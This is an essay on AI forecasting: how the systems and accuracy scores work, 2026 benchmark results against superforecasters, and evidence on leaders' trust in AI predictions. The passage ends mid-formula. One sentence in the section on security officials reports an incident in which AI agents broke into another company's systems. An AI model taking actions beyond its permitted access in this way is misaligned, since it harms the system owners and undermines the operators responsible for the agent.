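# Why decision-makers distrust AI predictions, and whether accurate track records will change that

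## AI forecasts and how their accuracy is scored

An AI forecast is an AI system's prediction of a future event, usually stated as a probability. The event may be an election result, a central bank's next interest rate decision, the outcome of a drug trial or the outbreak of a war. Governments and companies have long paid analysts, economists and consultants for such predictions. Since 2024, researchers have held contests between AI systems and the best human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. By the second half of 2026, the two groups had become difficult to distinguish by accuracy on the kinds of questions used in these contests.

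People who run organisations have ignored accurate predictions from both statistical formulas and human forecasting teams, and they may do the same with AI. Explanations for this reluctance differ. People may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, accurate forecasts may harm the interests of those in charge, the forecasts may not answer the questions leaders face, or the caution may simply be reasonable. An opposing view is that a long enough run of accurate forecasts will persuade leaders to trust AI. To assess that view, readers need to know something about what the systems do and how researchers score them.

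### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters start from a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A developer then builds a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and advice about when to have more copies of the model work on parts of the problem. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that using one is like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive because the system does more work.

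The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the multi-stage scaffold used by Cassi AI, a company whose system led the main public comparison with human forecasters in mid-2026. The program first turns the question into sub-questions and search queries. If the question is whether a coalition government will fall before the end of the year, the sub-questions might cover how often similar governments have fallen over a similar period (the base rate), which partners have threatened to leave, and when the next confidence vote takes place. The program then retrieves documents and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts from this material, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Combining several estimates helps because their errors partly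 cancel.

Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a question about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, the system returned 7%, with 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, trials and regulatory approval would have to fit into the time left, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the country does not routinely count colds. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement among the three is reassuring, but it does not show that they are accurate, which cannot be checked until 2040.

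Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes how Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel for another. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks that human forecasters often substitute judgment for analysis they don't have time to do, and that a fast enough machine can do that analysis. He also notes that the agents cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

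### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability forecast was wrong. If a system gives an event an 80% chance and the event does not happen, the system may have erred, or this may have been the one case in five that it allowed for. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and score the whole set, which then serves as a track record.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time scores 1. The University of Virginia Library's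 *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to do better than uninformed guessing.

To see why the gap is squared, suppose an event really has an 80% chance of happening. The last column below gives the average score a forecaster could expect from each possible answer.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score when the true chance is 80% |
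|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the forecast is *f* and the true chance is *p*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call this kind of scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that exaggeration and hedging both worsen the expected score. The second term is the part of the error that comes from chance. No skill removes it if the event really is uncertain, so even an ideal forecaster's score on hard questions stays well above zero.

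Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration is useful to anyone who has to weigh consequences against probabilities, but it doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance. Another gives an 80% chance to half of them, of which 40 happen, and a 20% chance to the other half, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a better score of 0.16, since lower scores are more accurate.

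### Superforecasters and the ForecastBench index

The human standard in these comparisons comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent cold war analysts disagreed about almost everything, and began collecting expert predictions that could be checked against events. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that the experts did barely better than chance. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, was more hopeful. It reported that large forecasting tournaments, funded by a US intelligence research programme, had identified a small group of people with lasting skill, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. The economist and columnist Tim Harford retells this history in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), and notes that Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark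 ForecastBench.

In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced ForecastBench with 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank. They put the questions to dozens of language models and collected forecasts from members of the public and superforecasters. The leading models at the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median public forecast.

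The benchmark still uses two types of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from statistical series such as economic indicators, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions, which more often concern one-off events, come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Language models are well suited to dataset questions, which mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates.

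Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported its results on a scale from 0 to 100, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and so scores 50 on the index. Perfect foresight scores 100. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, though it is easy to mistake for one. The calibrated forecaster above, who said 80% or 20%, was on the right side of even odds 80 times out of 100, yet a Brier score of 0.16 converts to an index of only 60. Kučinskas and his co-authors give the opposite case, in which a forecaster says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not. That forecaster is right every time and scores 51.

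One small drawback of the friendlier scale is that the index, unlike the Brier score, is not strictly proper, so forecasters can sometimes expect a higher score by misreporting their beliefs. On a single question, the index equals 100 minus the gap in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely would therefore expect 68 points from forecasting 80% and 80 points from forecasting 100%. The index was first described as strictly proper, but after a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and published an addendum. The order of the leaderboard does not change, because a lower average Brier score always converts to a higher index.

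ForecastBench also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, since different forecasters answer different sets. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data, shows how this works for the superforecasters. On 57 market questions with known outcomes, their Brier score was 0.0830, which was 0.0173 better than the market price's 0.1003. Subtracting that margin from the market's average score across the whole pool of questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, or an index of 75.6. The pool average changes as new questions resolve, so only scores from the same date are comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and hadn't changed them. The same change in the average probably explains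 why their overall score appears as 70.6 in one account and 68.9 in another.

### How accurate AI forecasts were by late 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi AI's system and about 15% for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, all well above the 5% threshold at which researchers conventionally declare a difference. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 entries placed above the superforecasters in the preliminary rankings.

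Harford's figures, from September, use a scale on which a dart-throwing chimpanzee gets 50 and an oracle gets 100. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The top two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.0967 and 0.0973. All four groups are closer to the chimpanzee than to the oracle, as Harford observes, so a leader who followed the best human or AI forecaster would still often be surprised.

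AI models reached parity with superforecasters sooner than the benchmark's trend line had projected. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, the best models trailed superforecasters by 2.7 points, equal to a little over a year of progress at the rate they were improving. The trend line projected parity in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The Institute qualifies its July finding because it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment questions whether the leading systems forecast independently or merely repackage market prices. The objection deserves an answer, even though the company sells superforecasters' services.

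Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same months avoid the problem of comparing machines with old human answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two. One, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and has about fifty questions. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July forecasters on the site put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a bot with the username laertes was leading by 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, and in September an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time. The 15% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.72, though one such miss tells us little about the forecasters. With so few questions, luck plays a large part in who comes first, and De Neufville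 likens results of this sort to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

The other contest, FutureEval, is a better test of whether machines have caught up, because it matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In Metaculus' spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered some of them. Points are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, this falls to minus infinity for anyone who gave the true outcome no chance. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen barely changes the Brier score (0.980 against 0.998), while the natural logarithm drops from −4.6 to −6.9.

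*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, contains the newest figures. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
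| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer lead of 0.26 points was close to a tie. Its p-value is 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear in more than nine samples out of ten. This does not prove the teams are equal, because variation between questions could mask a modest true difference in either direction. The best professionals also still have some edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The result does not extend to bots in general, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

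Taken together, the contests suggest that the best specialised AI systems roughly match the best people on short-range questions with clear answers. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised ones. He says the systems are probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs or a decision is made.

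It is unclear whether AI will pull clearly ahead of human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error is chance, the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the Brier formula, and that people are already near the limit. A tie in 2026 fits their view, but it fits equally well with AI that is still improving and happens to be passing the human level now. Even if the tie is permanent, decision-makers could get forecasts as accurate as a superforecaster team's without paying thousands of dollars and waiting weeks.

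### Believing, using and deferring

"Trust" can mean several attitudes to a forecast, and a finding that leaders distrust AI predictions could refer to any of them. In a hypothetical case, a shipping company can spend $1 million to reroute its vessels or risk losing $10 million if a strait closes. On those figures alone, rerouting pays whenever the chance of closure exceeds 10%. An AI system with a good track record estimates the chance at 15%.

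The director believes the forecast if she thinks 15% is about right. She uses it if she takes it into account in her decision, perhaps weighing it alongside her promises to customers and her captains' opinions before rerouting half the fleet. She defers to it if it alone determines her decision, as it would under a standing rule that the company reroutes whenever the system gives more than 10%. She can believe the forecast without using it or deferring to it. For example, she may fully accept the figure and still keep every ship on course because she has guaranteed delivery dates, or because she would have to explain to the board why she spent $1 million to avoid something that was unlikely to happen.

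A decision-maker can partly rely on a forecast. If the director's own estimate was 5% and she revises it to 9% after seeing the 15% forecast, she has moved four tenths of the way towards it. Psychologists measure reliance in much this way, by how far a person's answer moves towards the advice. She has taken the forecast seriously, but if her threshold for rerouting is 10%, she still does not reroute.

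A track record gives the director a reason to believe that an event forecast at 15% has about a 15% chance of happening. It does not directly affect her delivery guarantees or her board, and it does not show what a closure would cost. De Neufville thinks that working out how to use accurate forecasts may prove harder than producing them, because decision-makers struggle to know what to do with the probability of one outcome alone. They also want to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that.

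Alexander offers himself as an example of someone who trusts AI forecasters' record but doubts a particular forecast. He thinks it would be foolish to doubt them on ordinary questions about elections and wars. But when he asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause on which his own movement was spending heavily, they put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at and kept his hopes for the treaty. Even someone who fully believed the forecasts could support the spending, since a 1% chance can justify a large expense if the benefit is large enough.

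## How far senior leaders distrust AI predictions today

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether senior leaders distrust AI predictions is mixed. Security officials say they want AI to help them anticipate threats, though many doubt its reliability. Finance departments report a sharp rise in their use of AI for forecasting. When researchers tested executives, those who consulted ChatGPT seemed to trust it too much. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and people's answers can differ from their behaviour. A finance chief may express doubts about AI and still use it every week, or may use it only because her chief executive told her to.

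### What security officials say

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

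Most of these officials still think AI could help with intelligence work, much of which is forecasting. When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, second only to cybersecurity and defence at 78%. In a separate question about the armed forces, 61% saw a major opportunity in intelligence analysis and predictive threat assessment.

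Their written answers were more doubtful. Many respondents called current systems unreliable and wanted AI to assist expert judgment, not replace it. One thought that AI could make a good analysis better and a bad one worse. Another wanted to keep it out of national security decisions altogether. Several complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and so has to trust companies' claims. A public track record could partly address this complaint, at least for forecasting.

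The 42 respondents who answered questions on nuclear weapons were even more wary. Half were concerned about adding AI to the systems that commanders use to control nuclear forces, and 21% were positive. Erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations were among the top three risks for 62% of respondents. The same share chose automation bias under time pressure, in which leaders with little time accept a machine's output without checking it. One respondent feared that leaders would be overconfident in AI's ability to predict an adversary's response.

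In the full survey, 96% of respondents said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A person can refuse to defer to AI on such decisions and still believe its forecasts.

The survey is useful because officials this senior rarely take part in research, but the sample is not representative. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their respondents are probably more interested in AI and its risks than their peers are. The published results also include no multiple-choice question about whether respondents would act on an AI forecast.

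The survey closed the day before the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey also closed just before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The responses therefore don't reflect either event, though the forecasting news might have raised officials' confidence in AI predictions and the break-in might have lowered their confidence in AI generally.

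### What finance chiefs say

Some business surveys suggest that companies are adopting AI predictions quickly. *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which found that the use of AI for financial forecasting rose from 58% to 76% in a year. Forecasting was the most common use of AI in finance departments, ahead of risk assessment at 67% and process automation at 56%. Only 35% of respondents thought they were at least moderately effective at measuring the return on their AI spending.

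Surveys like this are weak evidence. Consultancies sell help with AI, so they benefit if everyone seems to be adopting it. The category is also loose, since a company might report "AI forecasting" whether a model sets its sales forecast or a chatbot only words the commentary. Using AI also doesn't imply trusting it. WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 431 finance leaders in which 86% used AI tools, but 70% said that top management had ordered the finance department to use AI.

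Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Firm Data on AI* that paid online surveys of executives attract impostors, who in some cases make up more than 80% of respondents. They also point out that estimates of AI use vary widely. A paid internet survey by McKinsey put the share of organisations using AI at 88% in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey put it at about 9% in 2024 and about 18% by December 2025. Differences in timing and in who answers explain some of the gap, but it is so wide that no single figure deserves much weight.

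Claims that leaders distrust AI can be just as weak. Gartner's *AI Can Generate Forecasts Faster Than CFOs Can Act on Them* (2026) argues that AI now updates forecasts faster than finance chiefs can interpret them, and that leaders trust a forecast more when they know what changed and why. This is plausible, but Gartner gives no data for it and sells advice to finance chiefs. Fortune cites a report from Harvard Business Review's research service in which only 6% of companies fully trusted AI to run core business practices. That figure does not contradict Protiviti's 76%, because a company can use AI forecasts in its budget without fully trusting AI to run its core practices.

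Duke University runs the CFO Survey with two Federal Reserve banks, and none of them sells consulting. The Richmond Fed (2025) reported in December that finance chiefs expected AI to improve the speed and accuracy of decisions. This expectation is about AI in general, so it doesn't show how they would treat a particular forecast.

### How much executives use AI

Yotzov and colleagues provide much better evidence on executives' own use of AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked the same questions of almost 6,000 executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The American and British teams recruited participants by telephone to confirm who they were, and did not pay them.

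| Executive's own use of AI in a typical working week | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

The executives surveyed used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. This is modest, but it does not suggest that executives are unusually reluctant, since American executives averaged 1.7 hours and American employees in a similar survey averaged 1.8. In Britain, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. Hours of use do not show what the executives asked or whether they believed the answers.

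### The Nvidia share-price experiment

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in Harvard Business Review, reports an experiment on whether AI changes what executives believe. About 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what the price would be a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Finally, everyone made a second forecast.

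| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the price forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because they imply a precision that nobody has about next month's share price.

ChatGPT was probably a poor adviser on this question. The version in the experiment had no live market data, and Nvidia's share price had been rising steeply. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to forecast that recent trends in a share price will continue, although individual stocks' short-term returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, with ranges that were too narrow. The executives' second forecasts had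 much the same faults.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiment is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and talking to colleagues pushed forecasts in different directions. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, since every forecast was about Nvidia. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the ChatGPT group's forecasts might have been the more accurate ones. Part of the gap between the groups may also be due to discussion, since the researchers suggest that colleagues may restrain one another's optimism. A third group that reconsidered its forecasts alone, without ChatGPT, would have helped to separate the effects.

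Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that executives instinctively dismiss a machine's predictions. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think that ChatGPT's detailed and confident answers impressed many participants, who then trusted those answers over their own judgment. The experiment did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, executives may trust a detailed, confident answer from a system with no forecasting record more than a bare probability from a system with a good record.

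### What ministers do

Some heads of government openly take advice from AI. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often asks tools like ChatGPT for a "second opinion". He told a newspaper that he asks what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. He uses these tools to test ideas and still makes the decisions himself.

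Politicians can also trust AI too much. According to OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025), Kristersson's deputy, Ebba Busch, gave a major speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to a journalist. She later apologised. The case shows that a senior politician can repeat a chatbot's output in public without anyone checking it, though the error did not involve forecasting.

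The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in announcing AI advisers for its leaders. In June 2025 the Dubai Media Office announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026. In September 2026 the cabinet approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, which the Dubai Media Office describes as analysing policies and laws, assessing their impact and making recommendations. Assessing what a law would do if passed is a form of conditional forecasting. However, these are the government's own announcements, and they are not evidence that ministers follow the advice.

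### Forecasts compared with summaries and drafts

Leaders might accept AI as a writing assistant but distrust it as a forecaster. Writing is among its most common uses. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 41% of firms used language models to generate text, more than used any other kind of AI. Swedish members of parliament use AI to help write motions and don't disclose it, according to Chalmers' *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the number of US defence personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43% of the workforce. The Pentagon's technology chief praised AI for taking five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

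This pattern does not show that leaders distrust forecasts. An official can check a draft against its source papers the same day, but has to wait months to find out how a forecast turned out. Many leaders have probably never seen a forecast from one of the best AI systems, which are still new. Executives may also see little need for AI forecasts on some questions, since those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly accurately.

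Organisations also already use AI for some predictions. Finance teams forecast revenue with it, and Rogelberg notes that the US Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct. Such predictions draw on many similar cases. A manager comfortable with them might still doubt an AI forecast of a coup or a trade war, but the surveys do not measure the same leaders' views on both.

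US federal agencies provide a rough count of how often AI largely determines an outcome. In 2025 they reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, and had to label a use "high-impact" if AI was the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3%. The figure covers every kind of AI, relies on agencies' own reports, and includes decisions far below cabinet level. Brookings also interviewed federal technologists, who described a culture that avoids risk. Some senior officials were interested in AI but had no money to spare for it, and others did not understand it or had no time to learn, so outsiders could mistake a lack of money or time for distrust.

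### What leaders decide

Many senior people use AI, and some accept its answers too readily. Security officials who work on AI policy have serious doubts about its reliability and want people to keep control of the gravest decisions. Hardly anyone has measured whether leaders give too little weight to AI forecasts with a good track record, so the evidence does not establish that they do.

A direct test would record a leader's own probability for an event, give her an AI forecast and the system's track record, and then record her revised probability and what she did. A comparison group would receive the same forecast from human experts, since leaders may ignore those too. The Nvidia experiment resembles this test, but Parra-Moyano and colleagues asked participants for a price, not a decision to buy or sell, and there was no ChatGPT track record to show them. Psychologists have run many experiments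 closer to this design, though mostly with ordinary participants rather than senior leaders.

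## The case that a proven record will win adoption

Optimists about AI forecasting expect leaders to become less reluctant to use it as evidence of its accuracy accumulates. This hope predates AI forecasters, though AI has made the case for it stronger. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement arguing that prediction markets could greatly improve public and private decisions, as Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) recounts. The same year Paul Tetlock, Philip Tetlock's son, and his co-authors asked Wall Street Journal readers to imagine a president with a crystal ball that showed how a drug benefit would affect the Medicare budget, and wrote that such crystal balls were "within our grasp".

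### From accuracy to adoption

Researchers can measure the accuracy of AI predictions in public, as they did in the contests where the best AI systems performed about as well as the best people. Few consultants or in-house analysts offer their clients a comparable record.

Leaders then have to hear of the record and believe it. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in July, thinks AI has an advantage over human superforecasters here. Someone who commissions superforecasters has to explain to colleagues who these people are and why anyone should listen to them. An AI forecaster is a branded product that everyone can use, so it could build a reputation like that of the election forecaster Nate Silver. Alexander also expects people who scoff at a human's "11% chance" to accept the same figure from a machine, because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. He offers no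 experiment to support this guess about psychology.

The next premise is that those who ignore accurate forecasts will lose money, votes or wars to those who use them. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, on the stakes. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and he estimates that forecasting individual strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. His calculation is rough, and it assumes that a better forecast would have changed what the government did.

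The newsletter post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disputes how much there is to gain from AI forecasts. Its writer and several co-authors once compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office takings. The markets were better by a very small margin. If AI forecasts have a similarly small advantage, a company loses little by running a quick poll instead. However, sports and films provide many similar past cases for building a simple model, and a minister worried about a coup has far fewer. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander thinks AI might improve on prediction markets by 4 to 12 points, and argues that this would still be very useful.

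If this is right, AI forecasting should spread as organizations that don't use it either copy those that do or lose out to them. Alexander expects companies to ask AI forecasters how much a new product line will earn, partly because their investors will be asking too, and political consultants to ask how a particular advertisement would change a candidate's chances. Competitive pressure is strongest where rivals and investors punish mistakes quickly, as in finance. It is weaker for a government ministry, which has no competitor that can take over its work.

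Each of the main explanations of leaders' reluctance denies a different part of the argument.

| Step in the optimistic argument | Explanation that denies it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can measure accuracy in public | Caution is reasonable, because a good record on past questions may not carry over to the next one |
| Leaders will learn of the record and believe it | People lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer than a person |
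| Those who ignore the forecasts will lose to those who use them | The forecasts do not answer the questions leaders face, so ignoring them costs little |
| Use will therefore spread | Accurate forecasts can harm the people in charge, as the economist Robin Hanson objects, so leaders may refuse what would help their organisations |

### Forecasts in minutes, on any question

The optimists of 2007 had no cheap way to get a forecast on demand. Alexander got his forecast about colds in five minutes for $8, and he estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars for it. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview from the same summer, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says one of the best AI forecasts costs a dollar or two to produce. At the price Alexander paid, a department could buy 1,250 forecasts for the $10,000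 that a human team might once have charged to answer a single question.

At that price, people can use forecasts where they would never have hired anyone. Alexander says that only a few institutions commission superforecasters, for a few very important questions, and that it makes the news when they do. He compares the change to the move from hiring a scribe and baking a clay tablet to pressing "send".

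Users can also ask an AI system their own questions. Prediction markets cover a few topics that interest gamblers, and Alexander complains that traders exploit badly worded rules for deciding whether an event happened. An AI system has no money at stake, so a user can tell it what she means and ask follow-up questions. De Neufville thinks this flexibility matters more than accuracy alone, because decision-makers need to explore many alternatives, and convening human forecasters for each one is often too slow and expensive.

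A forecaster that can answer any question helps only people who know what to ask. In late 2023 Schwarz showed an early AI forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers, and was shocked that they could not think of anything to forecast, although they made decisions all day that depended on the future. The system was not very accurate, but the managers got stuck before its accuracy could matter. Fast forecasts may also have a drawback. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and a leader who gets a forecast in five minutes misses that discussion.

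### Trading profits as evidence

A trading profit could persuade people who have never heard of a Brier score. The market supplies the questions and the opponents, so nobody has to appoint judges or agree on test questions. Alexander reports that the founder of Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction markets. FutureSearch told him it was beating the stock market by 25%. He believes both claims, and suggests that when AI forecasters disagree, people should follow the one that wins money from the others.

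There is good reason to treat profit as a demanding test. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trader who buys a contract at 99 cents and turns out to be right has shown almost nothing, because everyone expected the event. But a trader who keeps buying at 20 cents and wins much more than one time in five has estimated the odds better than the crowd.

Schwarz warns against treating profits as proof of forecasting skill, although his own company, FutureSearch, trades. He says most of the money made in financial and prediction markets does not come from better forecasting. The AI systems making money on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, mostly quote prices to other traders, exploit price differences between markets, or react to news slightly faster than others. FutureSearch's own trading profits fluctuate too much to show much. Profits from real forecasting skill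 might also stay hidden. Hedge funds have hired superforecasters, but the funds are so secretive that Schwarz doubts outsiders would find out if one had made money from superforecasting.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined about a day of trading in Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin. Traders who posted offers and waited for others to accept them gained $45,300 as a group, while ordinary customers lost $66,700. Profit was closely tied to how people traded. But the most persistent offer-posters made 91.4% of their profit when the bets paid out, rather than by buying low and selling high beforehand, so some of them may also have known more than their customers.

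*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how greater accuracy can fail to bring greater profit. In one of its examples, an event has three possible outcomes, and a contract on each pays $1 if that outcome happens.

| Outcome | True chance | Market price | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 cents | 61% |
| B | 10% | 89 cents | 39% |
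| C | 85% | 1 cent | 0% |

Both the market and the forecaster are badly wrong, but the forecaster is closer to the truth overall, with a total squared error of 1.12 against the market's 1.33. The forecaster still loses money by following the natural strategy of betting where the two disagree most. That is outcome A, where the forecaster pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average.

An inaccurate forecaster can also make money. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 50 cents, and the forecaster puts the chance at 90%. The market price is closer to the truth, but the forecaster who buys at 50 cents still gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

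Gu and her co-authors prove that one family of strategies does turn greater accuracy into expected profit, as long as trading costs are low enough. The version matched to the Brier score makes the size of the bet proportional to the gap between forecast and price. For a single yes-or-no contract, let *f* be the forecast, *q* the price and *p* the true chance. A trader who buys 2(*f* − *q*) contracts, or sells if that number is negative, has an expected profit before costs of

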